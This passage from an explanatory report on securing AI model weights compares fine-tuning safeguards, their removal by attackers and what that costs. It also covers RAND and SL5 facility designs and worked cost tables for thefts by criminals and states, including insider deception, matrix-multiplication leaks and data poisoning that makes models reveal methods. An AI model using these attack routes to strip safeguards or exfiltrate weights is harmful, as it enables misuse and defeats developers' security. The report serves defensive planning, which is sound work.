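| Qwen3-8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.82 or more |
| Llama-3-8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.82 or more |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.82 or more |

These safeguards may therefore help when a customer accidentally includes some harmful examples in ordinary fine-tuning data, but they don't stop someone who deliberately trains the model for misuse.

Some attackers don't need to retrain the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning. On three sets of harmful requests, these methods raised the success rate against protected models from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its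 prompts or internal calculations with far fewer resources. A safeguard that withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps doesn't make these attacks any harder if the knowledge is still in the model.

Every safeguard that Hossain and colleagues tested lost at least some of its strength. They didn't test filtering or removable knowledge, so their findings don't contradict the 10,000-step result, but the evidence for that result comes mainly from attacks run by the method's own inventors. Shilov and colleagues' experiment gives it some outside support, since their filtered models also took six to seven times as many tokens to retrain as the one treated with RMU. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, so others can try stronger attacks.

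### From tokens to dollars

O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. The estimates below assume an H200 rents for $3 an hour and each token takes as much GPU time to process as in that attack. The first row uses the attack's batch size of 32,768 tokens per step.

| Task, for a model with 6.9 billion weights | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
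| 300 steps, roughly enough to undo many earlier safeguards | 10 million | 1.1 | $3 |
| The 10,000-step attack on a filtered model | 305 million | 34 | $102 |
| An attack ten times as long | 3 billion | 340 | $1,020 |
| Training the model from scratch | 550 billion | 61,000 | $184,000 |

Filtering raises the computing cost of an attack more than 30-fold, but only from $3 to over $100. The attack still costs less than a thousandth as much as training the model. An attacker who has to try 40 settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, would pay about $4,100. For a model with one trillion weights that uses all of them for every token, a single attack would cost about $15,000. That assumes the attacker needs the same number of tokens, but larger models tend to learn more from each example, so the actual cost could be lower.

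The data may cost far more than the computing. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, based on this figure, that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That exceeds the $10,000 budget of RAND's second-weakest class of attacker but is well within the $1 million budget of the third-weakest. Dangerous data might be harder to assemble than WMDP, which was designed to be fairly harmless. But nobody has established how good the data has to be, and an attacker who finds a ready-made collection avoids most of the expense.

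### Whether the added cost deters anyone

The case for these safeguards is that many people who might misuse a model have little money or skill. Someone who can follow instructions for a one-hour fine-tuning run may not be able to collect specialist documents, judge their quality and work out why the first attempts failed. Qi and colleagues criticize TAR but accept that such methods may raise an attacker's costs in some cases.

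The opposing view is that the extra training is trivial for anyone who can retrain a model at all. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a person who can run 100 training steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands. This objection is especially strong for stolen weights, because a group that can break into a guarded data centre can also afford the data and the GPUs.

Low-skilled users can also download a copy in which one capable person has restored the missing ability. People already share models with their refusals removed this way, though such copies may contain a backdoor. The safeguard then protects only until someone publishes the first restored copy, unless the people able to make one have reasons to keep it private.

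Filtering is easier to justify than TAR because it costs the developer little. O'Brien and colleagues' filter took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or roughly $8,600 at $3 per GPU-hour, and did no measurable harm to the model's other abilities. A developer that publishes its weights could reasonably pay that even if the filter deters only amateurs. TAR makes a model much less worth publishing, and a determined attacker can still remove the protection by repeating the attack a few times.

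## Combining the measures in a defended facility

Each measure closes or narrows only some of the routes to the weights, so a developer needs a set of measures that leaves no easy route open. RAND and the non-profit SL5 Task Force published three designs for such a set in 2026. The designs differ mainly in which attackers they are meant to stop and how much ordinary work the developer must give up.

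### RAND's controls for Security Level 3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls against organised criminals and insiders. A control is a single requirement, for example that two authorised people must approve certain commands. RAND adapted the controls from a catalogue by NIST, the US standards agency. Many high-security organisations already use that catalogue, so a developer may have some of the controls in place.

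RAND's 2024 study listed 38 attack vectors, including some that a criminal group could not carry out, such as a military takeover of the building. The controls address 31 vectors that RAND considers highly feasible.

RAND designed the set so that a developer can introduce it over six to twelve months, at about five to ten controls a week. Even a company with 261 of the controls in place could still leave a cheap route open to attackers.

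### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5, the level meant to protect against the most capable states, within six months of deciding to. Some of the preparation takes years, so *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts with the buildings, chips and staff that a developer would have to plan now to be ready by 2028 or 2029. The first draft has 43 controls in ten families, also based on NIST's catalogue. The list is short because it covers only measures with long lead times. A developer would also need most of the controls in existing high-security government standards.

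The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no connection to the outside world. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that train, run or study the model. Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware at its boundary limits how much data can leave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, so a researcher can't quickly try a change on the real weights. Experiments designed by an AI model run on isolated machines in the outer layer.

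Thiergart and colleagues have not chosen a limit for outgoing data. For example, a cap of 100 kilobits a second would allow 1.08 gigabytes out a day. At that rate, a 3.6-terabyte model would take about nine years to leak, or 104 days if compressed 32-fold. Under the same cap, 36,000 people could each receive ten pages of text a day, which is enough for a company's own researchers but far too little for a popular chatbot.

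This network has no outside connection, so a public chatbot couldn't run on it. The design is mainly for a developer that is close to automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more inside the company than as a product.

| Area | What the draft requires | Why a developer has to start early |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Rooms built to US rules for handling classified intelligence, with radio shielding and double-door entrances | Shielding is hard to add after construction |
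| Chips | AI processors that control access to their own memory, encrypt their links and resist physical tampering | Chip makers must include these features before they finalise a design |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting; only people at the top level may enter unescorted, and always in pairs | The company has to build a vetting programme and rescreen top-level staff every 13 months |
| Links between sites | Two encryption devices in series, from different makers | The developer has to qualify two suppliers |
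| Incoming data | A separate holding area until the data passes screening | Reliable screening still needs research |

Current chips don't meet these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell isolates its memory using the CPU's trusted execution environment, whose makers do not claim that it resists physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also want protection against attacks that combine permitted operations to leak data. For example, a program allowed to multiply matrices and send out the results could leak the weights by multiplying them by an identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged.

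The draft leaves several problems unsolved. Private companies can't vet staff as thoroughly as governments, so they may need government help. Nobody can yet reliably detect poisoned data made by a sophisticated attacker. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by a leading state. If they can't, a developer that trains one model at several sites might have to carry updates between them on disk, perhaps once a day.

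### A data centre that only runs finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility that is also meant to reach SL5 but only runs already-trained models, so its designers can leave out much of what training and research require.

The facility has separate partitions, so an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically control the rest. For example, the machines that receive requests need not share a network or memory with those that hold the weights.

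RAND's design uses one-way links called data diodes. A typical diode is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can send data backwards. If a link carries only incoming requests, an intruder can't use it to take weights out. Answers have to leave by another link, which would need an egress limit. One-way links also give the sender no confirmation that data has arrived, so it has to repeat messages or add error-correcting data.

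An intruder might next attack the rules for passing messages between partitions. RAND therefore recommends formal verification, a mathematical proof that these rules work as specified. Testing can try only some messages, because even a 64-byte message has 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) possible contents. A proof covers all of them, but only for the properties the designers specified. If they forgot that someone could send a signal through the timing of messages, the proof wouldn't reveal the omission.

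Proofs become harder as a system grows, so the designers leave out every feature the facility doesn't need and develop the remaining parts specially for it, down to the circuits. The software then has to stay fixed, because a change could invalidate the proof. An urgent repair or a new feature may have to wait for another round of verification. The facility also limits outside connections and physical access. RAND therefore recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for general use.

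### What developers have built, tested and claimed

RAND thinks such a data centre could be built today with proven technology, and recommends that others begin detailed design and prototyping. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay, that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. The two views are compatible because RAND's data centre gives up training and much of its flexibility. Nevo suggested starting with small pilot facilities that only run models, and estimated that full-scale ones would cost tens of billions of dollars.

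There seems to be no public report of anyone building a complete facility to either SL5 design, or of an outside team trying to break into one. The claim that these designs would stop a state therefore rests on expert judgement. Tests of individual parts are useful but don't show how the parts work together. The SL5 draft requires operators to test whether data can escape, but lets them decide how often. Nevo proposes stricter testing, in which US intelligence and military specialists attack the facility every quarter using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials.

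Developers' own statements are also limited evidence, partly because they are commitments about future protection, not results of outside inspections. Anthropic's 2025 security standard excludes attacks by states that target the company specifically. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned in 2025 to use only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have changed their plans since.

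The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice among frontier developers falls short of SL5. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the group's draft standard, but that doesn't show that their companies meet it. A company that adopted the draft could certify its own buildings, because its chief security officer may act as the accrediting authority. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question.

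### A criminal group attacks a rented service

Suppose a developer serves a text-only model from rented data centres, and a criminal group of ten professionals with a budget of $1 million wants the weights. The prices in the table are invented, and each combines money, time, skill and risk into one figure in thousands of dollars. Each column adds one measure to those before it.

| Route | At present | Two people must approve copying | Stray copies deleted | Confidential computing | Egress cap and replay checks |
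|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick an employee into giving up a login | 30 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 2,000 |
| Take a forgotten copy from research storage | 50 | 50 | closed | closed | closed |
| Bribe a data-centre administrator | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Bribe employees who can copy the weights | 400 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Break into the program that serves the model | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 3,000 |
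| Cost of the cheapest route | 30 | 50 | 250 | 600 | 1,200 |

The developer first defends against stolen logins, the cheapest route for an attacker. If two people must approve any copying of the weights, one stolen login or one bribed employee is not enough. This takes some of the researchers' time but hardly raises the total cost of an attack, because the forgotten copy is almost as cheap to steal. Once the developer deletes that copy, the weakest point is the administrator of the rented building.

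Confidential computing prevents the administrator from reading the weights with ordinary software tools. Because forging attestation is cheap, the developer should release decryption keys only to processors on an approved list, in places it trusts. In a rented building, that means trusting the landlord's guards and technicians. The remaining cheap way to steal the weights is through the serving program, which can read them even inside a protected machine. An egress cap and replay checks make this slow and risky for the attacker.

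The cheapest way to steal the weights now costs more than the group's budget. If the developer had bought only confidential computing, the group could still have stolen them for $30,000.

The group can also distil the model instead of stealing its weights. At about $320,000 for 16 million exchanges, distillation is now much cheaper than theft, though the copy would probably be less capable.

### The same service against a state with an insider

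Now suppose the attacker is a state with 100 specialists and $10 million, and one of the two people who approve copying works for that state. The prices in this table are also invented, but they are in millions of dollars.

| Route | With the four measures above | No readable copies, and only signed code | Own guarded building | No outside connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insider deceives the other approver | 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
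| Enter the data centre and tamper with a server | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 | 8 |
| Break into the serving program with the insider's help | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Tamper with equipment before delivery | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cost of the cheapest route | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 |

The approval rule now gives little protection, because the insider only has to persuade a colleague that a harmful copy is routine. The developer can remove every procedure that produces a readable copy and let only reviewed and signed code access the weights. The insider would then have to get malicious code past the reviewers.

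The next weakness is the rented building, where a state can plausibly place a technician who could tamper with one of the listed processors. Moving the model to the developer's own guarded data centre closes off that approach, but it requires a new building and may cause years of delay.

The serving program is harder to protect, because the insider may know how the replay checks work or be able to obtain the secret seeds. Taking the model offline would make this theft much more expensive but would end the public service. The developer has to either accept that the state can steal its best model for $1.5 million, or keep that model offline and sell access to a less valuable one.

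This attacker can afford to steal even the offline model. The cheapest theft costs $5 million, which is half the state's budget for this operation and 0.5% of the $1 billion that RAND assumes for a top-priority operation. Adding reviewers would raise the cost further, but each one slows the developer's work.

### Why the prices go out of date

New techniques can make an attack route cheaper even when the defences stay the same. For example, a developer that estimated the cost of a physical attack on a server before Chuang and colleagues built their cheap equipment would have overestimated how well the server was protected.

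AI could make skilled labour cheaper for many attack routes at once. Nevo expects attackers with less funding to benefit, and attackers to adopt new tools faster than defenders, who have to test them, get approval and coordinate the rollout.

Suppose that labour makes up three-quarters of the criminal group's $3 million price for breaking into the serving program, and that AI cuts the cost of labour to a tenth. The labour then costs $225,000 instead of $2.25 million, and the total falls to $975,000. Breaking into the serving program becomes the cheapest route to the weights and is just within the group's budget, although the developer's defences haven't changed.

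The UK government's AI Security Institute measures this kind of skill with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. At $150 an hour, a person's attempt would cost about $3,000 in skilled labour, whereas a model could make many attempts at once. Small gains in reliability matter a great deal over so many steps. If the steps are independent, a model that completes each one 95 percent of the time succeeds in 19 percent of attempts (0.95³²), while a model that completes each one 99 percent of the time succeeds in 72 percent.

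Results from a simulation may not apply to a real company, where staff can respond to alarms. If each of 32 steps has a 5 percent chance of alerting staff, they will notice 81 percent of attacks, even if the attacking model never makes a mistake. A simulated network also doesn't measure how easily someone could bribe an employee or enter the building. The result is therefore better evidence of the cost of labour than of the total cost of stealing a well-guarded model.

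### Training know-how needs separate protection

The insider in the example could help the state in an easier way, by describing how the developer trains its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for stealing such know-how. Most are the same as for weights, but these six are specific to know-how:

- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- approaching former employees
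- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later reveals what it has learned about the developer's methods.

An egress limit does little against most of these, since a 500-word description of a method takes up about 3 kilobytes, roughly a billionth of a 3.6-terabyte model.

Stolen methods may be worth more to an attacker than a single stolen model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, an attacker who is two years behind and steals current methods could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power.

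The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the know-how so that few people have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for know-how, matched to the same attackers as the levels for weights. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, document labels and monitoring for insiders. At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption, and the company restricts travel and remote work. It may also plant false details in documents to help trace leaks. At level 5, no one may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff may have to live on site. Keeping compartments separate is especially difficult in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

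These recommendations rest largely on the judgement of 20 experts, who disagreed about the stricter measures. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and radio shielding were worth the cost, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels. A developer can begin with need-to-know sharing and a proper exit procedure for staff. Both cost little, and the experts thought that even an amateur could exploit a former employee.
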